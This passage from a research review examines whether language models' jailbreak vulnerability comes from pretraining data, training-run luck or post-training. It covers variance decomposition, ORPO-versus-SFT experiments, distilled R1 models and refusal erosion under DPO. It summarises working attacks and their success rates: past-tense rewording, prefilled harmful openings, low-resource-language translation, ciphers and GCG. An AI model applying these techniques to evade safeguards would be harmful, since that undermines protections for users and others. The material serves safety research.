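Correlation doesn't reflect differences in models' overall failure rates. If one model answered every jailbreak ten percentage points more often than another, their correlation would still be 1. The data recipe could therefore strongly affect how many prompts work while having little influence on which ones do.

To test this, Chang and colleagues averaged each model's rates over all the jailbreaks and split the variance of these averages into three parts. The data recipe accounted for 49% (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). These intervals are very wide.

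One unusual recipe probably accounts for much of the 49% attributed to recipe choice. It kept only the 3% of documents that a classifier for educational text scored highest, and its models failed to refuse 66.4% of the time by WildGuard's labels, compared with 57.6% for the next recipe. Dropping it from the published averages lowers the share attributed to recipe choice from 51% to about 28% on WildGuard's uncorrected labels, assuming the other two components stay the same size. The pretraining run then has the largest share. The run also had the largest share when the team used a different judge, Qwen3Guard, which gave 23% for the recipe, 49% for the run and 28% for the post-training seed.

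The data recipe seems to affect how often a model breaks, but the evidence that it matters more than chance variation between training runs is weak. For over-refusal, the run accounted for 72% of the variance on harmless prompts and the recipe for 12%.

### How many models a comparison needs

These components also show how many models researchers need in order to compare two recipes. In Chang and colleagues' data, the average rate varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between runs of the same recipe (σ_B) and 2.1 points between post-training seeds (σ_P). If researchers train n_B base models per recipe and give each one n_P post-training seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average is

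SE = √(σ_B² / n_B + σ_P² / (n_B × n_P))

With one model, this gives a standard error of about 3.44 points. Comparing two recipes combines the errors of both, so the 95% margin on their difference is 1.96 × √2 × 3.44 ≈ 9.5 points.

| Base models per recipe | Post-training seeds per base model | Standard error | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.44 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.93 | 8.1 |
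| 2 | 1 | 2.43 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.99 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.79 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 1 | about 1.0 | 2.8 |

Most recipes in the study were less than 9.5 points apart. When the team compared recipes using one model each, they got the opposite order from the six-model averages 23.4% of the time. This rate fell to 0.6% for recipes at least 8 points apart.

Adding post-training seeds takes far less compute than adding pretraining runs. One round of post-training took about 30 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, compared with about 745 for one pretraining run. But extra seeds don't reduce the 2.7 points that come from the pretraining run. Even with unlimited seeds, the margin for one base model per recipe would stay at about 7.5 points. More jailbreak prompts or responses would help even less, since random sampling contributed only 0.15 points.

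The margins in the table assume that researchers already know how much runs vary. A team that estimates this from its own three models per recipe should replace 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which widens the margin from 5.5 to 7.8 points. The figures are also specific to these prompts and models. If they applied to models A and B from the earlier example, luck in training alone could explain a gap of five points between them, but not the actual gap of 20.

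### Where the result may not hold

The largest models in the study have one billion parameters, and they all come from one family. It is unclear whether the drop in correlation after a new run shrinks or grows with model size. The drop was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion, but with Qwen3Guard as the judge it grew from 0.112 to 0.147 over the same range. Neither trend is a good basis for predicting the drop in a model a hundred times larger.

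The 25 recipes may also be too similar to show how much data can matter, since they are mostly web text with different filtering and mixing. For the unusual recipe of educational text, changing the data lowered the correlation by 0.146, almost as much as the 0.179 from changing the run. More drastic changes to a corpus could therefore lower the correlation by much more than the average of 0.032.

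WildGuard, the judge, is another weakness because it often mistakes refusals for answers. Its average rate was 52.8%, which Chang and colleagues lowered to 27.8% after labelling a sample by hand. On the corrected scale, both the margins in the sizing table and the differences between recipes would shrink by about half. The judge could also distort the correlations. Models from the same run write very similar responses, so making the same mistake on both would make them look more alike than they are. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. Sharing a run still raised the uncorrected correlation, by 0.156 under their labels and 0.203 under WildGuard's. The interval for the estimate from human labels is 0.036 to 0.294, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

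The finding that the run matters most also depends on keeping post-training fixed. The team replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning with the same number from other public collections, left the rest of post-training alone, and compared models that shared a pretraining run but had different safety examples. The correlation was 0.558, versus 0.814 for different runs of that recipe with the same examples. Changing the safety examples therefore had a larger effect on which prompts worked than changing the pretraining run did. It also roughly halved the average success rate, from 49% to 25% as scored by the judge.

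Most of that fall in correlation came from prompts in WildJailbreak, whose training portion had been among the original safety examples. On the prompts built from attack templates, models that shared a run but had different safety examples still had a correlation of 0.821. When both models had the new examples, sharing a run mattered about as much as before, with correlations of 0.966 for the same run and 0.788 for different runs.

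### Chance in other safety experiments

Variation between responses from one trained model is easier to measure than variation between training runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Responses were least consistent for requests for copyrighted text and almost perfectly stable for requests about self-harm. Collecting more responses reduces this noise but doesn't show how a retrained model would behave. *SHARD* (2026) introduces an alignment method. Its researchers lacked the resources to retrain every model from several seeds, so they sampled five responses per prompt from models they had already trained. They acknowledge that this is no substitute for retraining.

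In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small chat models on harmless instructions, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Fine-tuning made the models substantially less safe in every case, so one run would have been enough to find the direction of the effect but not its size. The researchers note that with a single seed they could have reached a different conclusion on a subtler question, whether a higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful.

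Seeds can matter for much larger models too. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, using two seeds for each. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with the first seed, and the same two plus three others did with the second. For Llama 3.1 70B, the effect was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. Some of this variation could be noise in the scoring, and the test measures a different behaviour from answering jailbreaks.

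These experiments varied the fine-tuning of an existing model, so they can't show how much a new pretraining run would change. Comparing different base models doesn't show this either. Chang and colleagues cite *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, as evidence that biases follow the base model more than the instruction data. But base models usually differ in both their pretraining data and their training run, and separating their effects takes at least two runs on the same data.

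Few teams can pay for repeated pretraining runs. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests whether the text in a corpus affects a model's later alignment, reports that the cost of pretraining limited how well it could measure variation between seeds. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten seven-billion-parameter models, at about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours each. Until someone gives a set of larger runs the same safety training and attacks them all, nobody will know how wide the margins should be for the models that companies release. A team with one run per recipe can still report a difference between two checkpoints, but it needs an outside estimate of the variation between runs before it can attribute that difference to the recipes.

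## Testing whether post-training is the cause

Repeating post-training takes much less compute than repeating pretraining, so researchers can often test a claim about post-training instead of inferring it from attack rates. In controlled retraining, they train the same base model in two ways that differ in one chosen factor, then attack both versions. In the earlier example, they would give A's base model B's post-training and check whether its attack rate fell from 30% towards 10%.

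### How to run the experiment

Suppose a team suspects that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves models easier to jailbreak than preference optimisation does. The team should train one model with each method, using the same base checkpoint, prompts and number of steps. Sharing a checkpoint rules out the architecture, the pretraining data and luck in the pretraining run as causes of any difference. The team then attacks both models with the same jailbreaks and settings, and checks the judge's accuracy on each model's responses.

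Luck in post-training remains, so each version needs several seeds. In the repeated pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues attacked, the average rate had a standard deviation of 2.1 points between post-training seeds. If that figure holds elsewhere, the 95% margin on the difference between two methods with n seeds each is

1.96 × 2.1 × √(2/n)

This gives about 5.8 points with one seed per method, 3.4 with three and 2.6 with five.

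The attack rate can't be the only measurement, because a model that refuses everything or writes nonsense has a rate of zero. The team also needs to measure over-refusal on harmless requests and capability on ordinary tasks. Some of the harmless requests should look like jailbreaks, because a model may learn to refuse elaborate role play even when the request is harmless.

Comparing two post-training methods at identical settings isn't always fair. A learning rate that suits one method may leave the other half-trained, so the comparison would be between one method used well and another used badly. One solution is to try several learning rates for each method and choose between them based on capability, without looking at the attack rates.

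### Three methods on three base models

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, ran an experiment of this kind. (They are a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who compared judges.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B by three methods. The first was plain SFT. The second was SFT with reasoning, in which the example responses first explain why a request is safe or harmful. The third was ORPO, a form of preference optimisation that Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. ORPO adds a penalty to SFT:

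loss = −log P(better) − β log σ(log[odds(better) / odds(worse)])

P is the probability the model assigns to a response, averaged over its tokens, and the odds are P / (1 − P). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is ordinary SFT on the better response, and the second falls as that response becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The weight β was 0.1 in this study.

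The team attacked the models with 2,000 jailbreaks from WildJailbreak and 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, some of which were plain requests, and used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. To measure over-refusal, the team sent 250 prompts from XSTest that sound alarming but are harmless, and searched the replies for refusal phrases.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak ASR | StrongREJECT ASR | Over-refusal |
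|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| Llama | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma | None | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Gemma | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen | None | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
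| Qwen | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Post-training clearly matters. Three versions of Gemma with the same architecture and pretraining had WildJailbreak rates of 44.2%, 38.6% and 3.4%. A general increase in refusals doesn't explain ORPO's low rates, because the ORPO models refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than the SFT models did. But those prompts aren't written as jailbreaks, so a model that had learned to refuse the style of a jailbreak could do well on both tests. Testing the models on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which are written in that style, would have helped to check for this.

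The effect of reasoning examples depended on the attack. The examples cut StrongREJECT rates from 34.3% to 6.7% on Llama and from 31.0% to 7.9% on Gemma, but changed WildJailbreak rates by less than six points on every model. A claim that reasoning examples make a model safer should therefore specify which attacks it covers.

Some weaknesses remained after all three methods. Before training, Qwen gave harmful answers to more than 70% of requests written in a simple letter-substitution cipher or without their vowels. After ORPO, it still failed on 11 of the 60 requests without vowels (18.3%). It failed on only about 16 of all 420 prompts, so requests without vowels accounted for most of the remaining failures. This could be mismatched generalisation, in which case changing the training examples might help more than changing the method again.

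### What else differed between the methods

The ORPO and SFT models were trained on different data, although Nguyen and colleagues describe their design as holding the training data fixed "so only the training objective varies". The SFT models learned from 20,000 prompts: 16,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a collection of safety questions with safe and unsafe answers. ORPO needs a better and a worse response to each prompt, so the team matched the 4,000 prompts to the original BeaverTails collection and got a training set of 11,179 examples. That is fewer than the 16,000 harmless instructions in the SFT set, so the ORPO models must have seen fewer harmless instructions, and they apparently saw none.

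If all 11,179 examples came from BeaverTails, the ORPO models also had much more safety training. Every model went through its data three times, so counting repeats, the ORPO models would have seen about 33,500 safety examples and the SFT models about 12,000. The extra safety data could have lowered the attack rates even without the odds penalty. Some outside evidence also weighs against crediting ORPO itself. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Denis Janiak and others in which ORPO generalised worst for safety.

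Training one more SFT model per base model would separate the two explanations. Setting β to zero in the formula leaves plain SFT on the better responses, so the team could train on ORPO's own data without the penalty. If this version of Gemma had a WildJailbreak rate of 10%, the change of data would account for 34.2 of the 40.8 points between SFT and ORPO, and the penalty for the other 6.6. If the rate were 40%, the penalty would account for 36.6 points.

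The comparison between SFT with and without reasoning comes closer to changing only one thing, because both used the same prompts. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, so the models trained on it also learned from more text and from GPT-4o's style. A control could use GPT-4o explanations of the same length about something other than safety. For Qwen, the team also turned thinking mode on for the reasoning version and off for the other two. Qwen may already have had Alibaba's post-training, since the team describes it as a reasoning model and it refused 17.2% of harmless prompts before they trained it.

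The team used the same seed throughout and reports no repeated training runs. Its published intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't account for variation between training runs. With one seed per method, a gap of less than roughly 5.8 points could be due to that variation. ORPO's advantage over SFT on WildJailbreak is at least 16.5 points on all three models, too large to be chance by that margin. The effect of reasoning on WildJailbreak could be chance, since its largest gap is 5.6 points. The margin is only a guide because it comes from one-billion-parameter models with a different judge.

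The evidence is weakest on capability. The only scores come from the team's later experiments on the models' internals, with the intervention set to zero strength. On 200 four-option multiple-choice questions, the Llama versions scored 35.5% after SFT, 31.5% after SFT with reasoning and 28.5% after ORPO. Guessing would give 25%, and the margin of error on 200 questions is about six points. The ORPO version of Llama may therefore have been a rather poor model, and some of its safe responses may have been failures to answer. The scores are also unreliable, since the ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% in one experiment and 57.0% in another, although the model should have been unchanged in both.

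### Distilled models and their parents

Researchers who can't afford retraining can sometimes compare a released model with its parent, the model its developers started from. DeepSeek made this possible when it released six smaller models alongside R1. It produced them by distillation, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples from R1's development.

Li and colleagues, the Huawei team, attacked several of these models and their parents. The attack success rate changed most for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On AdvBench requests with imitated reasoning at the end of the prompt, it was 7.9% for the parent and 58.6% for the distilled model.

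But the comparison seems to use the wrong parent model. The reported parent is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, while *DeepSeek-R1* and DeepSeek's model card both list Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a later release. The 50.7-point rise therefore combines the effects of Meta's changes between the two versions with those of DeepSeek's distillation. Llama 3.3 would have to be far more vulnerable to the attack than Llama 3.1 to explain most of the rise, which seems unlikely. Llama 3.3's weights are public, so anyone could check by running the same attack on it, without training anything.

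The other pairs don't show the same pattern. Against the same kind of attack, distillation made Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-32B safer and made little difference to two other Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' conclusion that distillation causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". Most of these pairs are also a poor test of whether distillation weakens safety. Five of the six parents in DeepSeek's paper were base models, which refused few requests even before distillation. Only Llama 3.3 70B Instruct was instruction-tuned.

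DeepSeek's description of the examples suggests why a parent model's refusals might weaken. Of the 804,745 examples, 49% were mathematics, 26% were code, and 22% were general material such as writing, role play and factual questions. DeepSeek lists no separate category for safety. The distilled Llama learned to reason from examples produced by a checkpoint of R1 that DeepSeek had not yet trained with its safety scorer, and DeepSeek gave it no reinforcement learning afterwards that could have restored its refusals.

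Still, the cause may have nothing to do with R1 or with reasoning. Fraser and colleagues' small chat models also became less safe after fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and this was a far larger dose of fine-tuning. The missing control is the same parent, fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless data that doesn't come from R1. "Equal" has to mean tokens and training steps as well as examples. DeepSeek's examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total, and 800,000 short chatbot answers would be much less training. A full set of controls for the Llama model would look like this:

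| Training given to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | What it would mean if the attack rate was already near 58.6% |
|---|---|
| None | The weakness came from Meta's release |
| Harmless data from another source, equal in tokens and steps | Heavy fine-tuning of any kind is enough |
| DeepSeek's examples with the reasoning removed, repeated to equal the tokens and steps | The prompts and final answers are enough |
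| DeepSeek's full examples | The reasoning is needed, if the rate was low in the rows above |
| DeepSeek's full examples plus refusals | Adding refusals doesn't prevent the damage |

The distilled Llama is relevant to the claim that R1's training methods weakened its safeguards. If distillation weakened Llama's refusals, then a model can lose refusals without undergoing reinforcement learning itself. That would make it more plausible that reasoning training weakens refusals, since the instruction-tuned Llama had refusals to lose. R1 started from a base model, so it may never have learned robust refusals.

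Scoring complicates both comparisons. Li and colleagues counted harmful reasoning as a failure, and they acknowledge that their judge tends to flag harmless reasoning. The distilled model writes out its reasoning and its parent doesn't, so it had an additional way to fail. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench tests without its risk-control system, V3 had a safety score of 67.0%, while R1 scored 35.0% with its reasoning included and 58.0% with it hidden. Including the reasoning therefore widened the gap between the two models from nine points to 32. DeepSeek doesn't give figures with hidden reasoning for its jailbreak test, so it is unknown how much the reasoning contributed to the larger gap there.

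### Requests in the past tense

Researchers have also changed post-training to repair a failure, and then drawn conclusions about its cause. For example, in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion rewrote harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With up to 20 rewordings per request, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% to 88%. Questions about the future were less effective.

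Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service on a mixture of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense requests. The attack almost stopped working once the mixture contained enough of these refusals. The model may have been vulnerable because its original training lacked such examples, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this because the company hasn't published the training data.

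The two researchers also considered the explanation that a model treats questions about the past as questions about history, and so as more innocent than questions about the future. The model could have learned this from the large amount of harmless historical writing in its corpus. Training on past-tense refusals would probably repair the model in this case too. But it might also teach the model to refuse real questions about history, so an over-refusal test for this repair should include some.

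A later version of the paper also tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, and found them vulnerable, so the weakness wasn't limited to chat models of that generation.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed the more specific hypothesis that post-training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. If so, a model that starts with an apology will go on to refuse, but one that has started to comply will continue much as its base model would. They called this shallow safety alignment.

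To look for it, they compared aligned chat models with their base models, one token at a time, on harmful answers. At position k, the difference between the two models' predictions is

D(k) = Σ P_chat(w) log[P_chat(w) / P_base(w)]

where the sum runs over every possible next token w, given the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer. D(k) was large for the first few tokens and then fell sharply. Base models also became much safer when the researchers simply started their responses with the words of a refusal.

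These measurements fit the hypothesis, but they don't establish that shallowness makes models vulnerable. To test this, the team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on responses that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, so that the model learned to recover from a bad start. After this training, attacks that supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer succeeded about 3% of the time, down from about 42%.

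That result alone resembles the past-tense repair, because the training examples closely matched the attack. Better evidence is that the success rate of GCG, a string-search attack that the examples didn't contain, also fell from about 66% to 19% on AdvBench. A narrow patch would be less likely to have this effect. In a separate experiment, limiting how much later fine-tuning could change the first few tokens helped the model keep more of its refusals when it was fine-tuned on harmful examples. Both changes to training therefore had the effects the hypothesis predicted. Part of the improvement in the first experiment could still come from extra safety training of any kind. The control for that is to train on the same number of ordinary refusals, with no harmful opening.

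The weakness was still common in the models Li and colleagues tested in their 2026 paper. When they put imitated reasoning at the end of the prompt, attack rates rose on average by 5.0 points with the models' own reasoning off and 2.8 points with it on. The same text at the start of the reply raised them by 41.4 and 34.6 points. Li and colleagues suggest that developers rarely train models to question text that appears to be their own, and they cite a method that teaches models to refuse at any point in a response. They didn't retrain any of the 32 models to test this explanation.

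### From a repair to a cause

A successful repair by fine-tuning is weak evidence about a failure's cause, because fine-tuning can suppress many kinds of behaviour, whatever produced them. Suppose researchers consider two explanations of the past-tense failure equally likely: the refusal examples contained no past-tense requests, or the corpus taught the model that questions about the past are harmless. They might expect fine-tuning on past-tense refusals to work 95% of the time under the first explanation and 90% under the second. With these invented numbers, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06, so a successful repair raises the probability of the first explanation from 50% to only about 51%.

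The repair shows that adding those examples at the end of training lowers the attack rate. Adding them earlier might not have the same effect, because later training can weaken refusals. If the failure has several locations, the repair identifies one place to intervene but doesn't rule out the others.

As a control for the repair, the researchers could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same number of present-tense refusals. If that copy also stops answering past-tense requests, the model needed more refusal training in general, regardless of tense. If only the past-tense examples work, the model needed those in particular, but this still doesn't show why.

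To test whether missing examples cause a failure, researchers have to train models with and without those examples. They would post-train some copies of a base model on a set of refusals that includes past-tense requests, and other copies on the same set with those requests rewritten in the present tense, using several seeds for each. If only the second group fails on past-tense jailbreaks, the missing examples caused the failure in that training recipe. Applying the result to GPT-3.5 Turbo would also require knowing that OpenAI's refusal data had the same gap.

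Even this experiment would not test the effect of the pretraining corpus, because both groups of models would share one base model. A corpus with fewer harmless texts about past crimes and wars might have prevented the failure without any post-training examples of refusing past-tense requests. Testing this would require training new base models.

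## Testing whether pretraining data is the cause

Researchers can compare versions of a corpus without training a base model from scratch for each one. They can copy a partly trained checkpoint, continue pretraining each copy on different text, and then give all the copies the same post-training. Because the copies share everything before the split, this design can only test the effects of text that comes after it.

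### The last half-billion tokens

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, started with a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a fully open model from Ai2, taken after about 49 billion tokens of training. They trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, writing about how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. They then gave all six copies the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 response pairs that mainly rewarded helpfulness.

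To measure how much refusal a model loses in the last stage, the team defined refusal erosion. If R is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, then

E = R(after SFT) − R(after DPO)

The final refusal rate alone would not be enough, because a model can finish high either by starting high or by losing little.

After SFT, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. Their capability and instruction-following scores were also within about a point of each other, so a developer who tested them at this stage would have had no reason to prefer either. DPO then cut the web copy's refusal rate by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0. The gap was largest on the unsafe prompts from XSTest (a drop of 51.9 points against 35.7) and smallest on AdvBench (11.7 against 8.4). The weights of both copies changed by about the same amount,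 so a smaller update doesn't explain why the safety copy kept more of its refusals.

The position of the safety text in the training order mattered as well as its content. The team trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. Averaged over the three test sets, refusal fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on safety text last and by about 36 points in the copy trained on it first. So two developers could publish identical lists of training data and still have models that respond very differently to DPO.

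Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. The team used GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, to train the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. Reinforcement learning on pure arithmetic can therefore weaken refusals, which is relevant to the dispute over R1's safeguards. The result doesn't show that this happened to R1, which is hundreds of times larger.

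The result also held for Pythia 1B, a model from a different family. DPO lowered the web version's refusal rate by 25.3 points and the safety version's by 10.5. The three seeds in the main experiment covered SFT, DPO and evaluation, but not the extra pretraining, so this replication makes luck in that step a less plausible explanation.

The effect faded when the team split the copies off later in pretraining. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal at 49 billion tokens (on the full prompt sets, including some prompts that overlap with the safety text), 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 3.0 figure had a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds, so the true effect could easily be zero. The 500 million tokens were about 1% of the earlier training at the first split but only 0.0125% at the last. The effect also nearly disappeared when the team split at 49 billion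 tokens and used a window of 5 million, which suggests that the proportion matters. A developer would need 40 billion tokens of safety text to reach 1% at 4 trillion, but the team's collection had only 219 million, and nobody has tested whether 40 billion would work.

It is less clear that safety text in particular protects refusals, because the copy with synthetic textbooks ended with a refusal rate that was not significantly different from the safety copy's. Copying stock refusals is a poor explanation, since the writing about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. The safety copy of OLMo also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, and a harm classifier run on the answers showed at most a weak difference between the two. Some of the protection may therefore be a general reluctance to answer, although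 the two Pythia versions over-refused at equal rates. All the harmful requests were plain ones, so the difference under jailbreaks is unknown.

### Why the blame can't be divided

The table shows how often the web and safety copies failed to refuse, calculated from Lu and colleagues' figures.

| Last pretraining text | After SFT | After SFT and DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 10.5% | 42.7% | 32.2 points |
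| Safety text | 11.8% | 35.8% | 24.0 points |
| Web minus safety | −1.3 points | 6.9 points | 8.2 points |

If DPO and the pretraining text acted independently, DPO would add the same number of points in both rows. It adds 8.2 more points in the first row, so the two interact. DPO is a location of the failure for both copies, because leaving it out would lower the failure rate of either. The pretraining text is a location only if DPO follows. A team that tested the two texts on models with SFT alone would correctly conclude that the choice of text made almost no difference for those models.

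The interaction also makes each change's share of the blame depend on which change is counted first. The model with web text and DPO fails 30.9 points more often than the model with safety text and no DPO. Starting from the safer model, changing the text first lowers the failure rate by 1.3 points, and adding DPO then raises it by 32.2, so DPO gets 104% of the blame and the text gets −4%. Adding DPO first raises the rate by 24.0 points, and changing the text then adds 6.9, so DPO gets 78% and the text gets 22%. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 91% and 9%, but this is only a convention for dividing an effect that neither change would have produced alone, so a study should report the failure rates for all four models instead.

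Interactions also limit what a post-training experiment on a single base model can establish. The web and safety copies looked interchangeable before DPO, but the web copy's 32.2-point drop after it would be a poor prediction for the safety copy.

### Attacks in less-used languages

A well-known weakness of GPT-4 shows how an attack can lead to a training experiment, and how hard that last step is. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but to 53% in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. At least one of four low-resource languages (those with little available text) drew a harmful answer for 79% of the requests. The attacker had four chances there but only one in English, so a fairer comparison is with four widely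 used languages, which had a combined rate of 11%.

One explanation is that OpenAI's safety training had too few examples in these languages. Another is that the pretraining corpus had too little text in them, so the model learned enough to answer but not enough for refusals to carry over from English. Yong and colleagues attributed the weakness to the "linguistic inequality of safety training data" in their abstract, but acknowledged in their limitations section that they had not shown why the attack works. *Jailbroken*'s idea of mismatched generalisation covers both explanations, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

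Comparing released models doesn't show whether pretraining data is the cause either. *All Languages Matter* (2023) found that Llama 2 Chat was less safe than Vicuna in English but safer in other languages, and credited Llama 2's stronger base model. The Vicuna in that study was built on the first Llama, so the base models did differ, but the post-training differed too.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, ran a better test. They translated a set of safety examples into several languages, so that each language had the same amount of safety data, and trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on all of them. They tested it in five widely used languages, including English, and five less-used ones, including Hausa and Urdu. The table shows what share of the on-topic responses were harmful.

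| Version of Llama 2 7B | Widely used languages | Less-used languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
| After multilingual SFT | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| After multilingual SFT and reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |

Equal amounts of safety data therefore didn't make the model equally safe across languages. Part of the problem was the scoring model that guided the reinforcement learning, which picked the better of two responses 63.3% of the time in the widely used languages but 49.4% of the time in the others, about chance. Shen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was in pretraining.

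The experiment counts against a simple shortage of safety examples, but not against all explanations involving post-training. The examples came from a translation program that probably worked worst in the less-used languages, so their quality may have varied even though each language had the same amount of data. A model might learn little from refusals in garbled Hausa, even if its pretraining corpus contained plenty of good Hausa text.

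The size of the gap also depends on whether the harmful rate is calculated over relevant responses or all requests. After multilingual SFT, only 28.2% of responses in the less-used languages were relevant, against 37.8% in the widely used ones. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives harmful answers to roughly 20% of all requests in the less-used languages and 22% in the widely used ones. By an ordinary attack success rate, the less-used languages were therefore no more dangerous for this model. SFT still helped them less, since it lowered the rate from about 26% to 22% in the widely used languages but left it at about 20% in the less-used ones.

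Shen and colleagues also tested pretraining more directly, using ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra pretraining on multilingual text. After the same SFT, ALMA's harmful rate in the less-used languages was 68.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary Llama 2. They took this as evidence that more text in those languages helps. But the rate in the widely used languages also fell by 2.4 points, from 57.4% to 55.0%, so the gap stayed at 13.2 points. If a shortage of text caused the gap, the extra text should have narrowed it, though that text may have included too little of the five languages.

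A design like the one for OLMo could separate the explanations. Researchers would continue pretraining some copies of a checkpoint on good Hausa text and others on an equal amount of English. They would then train half of each group on refusals written by Hausa speakers and the other half on the same refusals in English.

| Which copies refuse harmful requests in Hausa | Explanation it supports |
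|---|---|
| All those with Hausa refusals | The safety examples were the bottleneck |
| All those with extra Hausa text | The corpus was the bottleneck |
| Only those with both | Refusals in Hausa need both |

The researchers would also need to test harmless tasks in Hausa, because a model that understands the language better can give more useful answers to harmful requests too.

Studies of model internals have narrowed the question but not settled it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether a refusal direction (a direction in the model's activations that influences whether it refuses) found in one language also controls refusal in others. It reportedly did so almost perfectly, except in Yoruba, the only truly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the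 analysis on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added. Directions from languages with at least partial safety worked broadly, while those from the least safe languages did not reliably control refusal in any language. Either too little Bashkir in the pretraining corpus or too few Bashkir refusals could produce that pattern.

### Models that won't help and models that can't

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the corpus, so that the model never learns it. This can lower an attack success rate without making the model refuse anything. If a harmful answer has to be useful to count, the rate is

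ASR = P(complies) × P(answer is useful, given that it complies)

Refusal training mainly lowers how often a model complies with jailbreaks, and filtering the pretraining corpus mainly lowers how often the resulting answers are useful. Suppose a model complies with 40% of jailbreaks and half of those answers are useful, for an attack success rate of 20%. A version trained on filtered data might comply with 60% but give useful answers in only 10% of those cases. Its attack success rate would be 6%, and a tester might wrongly conclude that it is better at refusing. If attackers supplied the missing facts and half of its answers became useful, the rate would rise to 30%, higher than the original model's.

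O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stricter filter used a list of terms related to biological threats and removed 8.42% of documents from the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% from the final stage. All the models had the same architecture and number of training tokens. The filtered models did no better than chance on specialist questions when the team scored possible answers one at a time. They showed no loss of general abilities. Because these models had no instruction tuning, they had not learned to refuse, so their low scores reflect missing knowledge.

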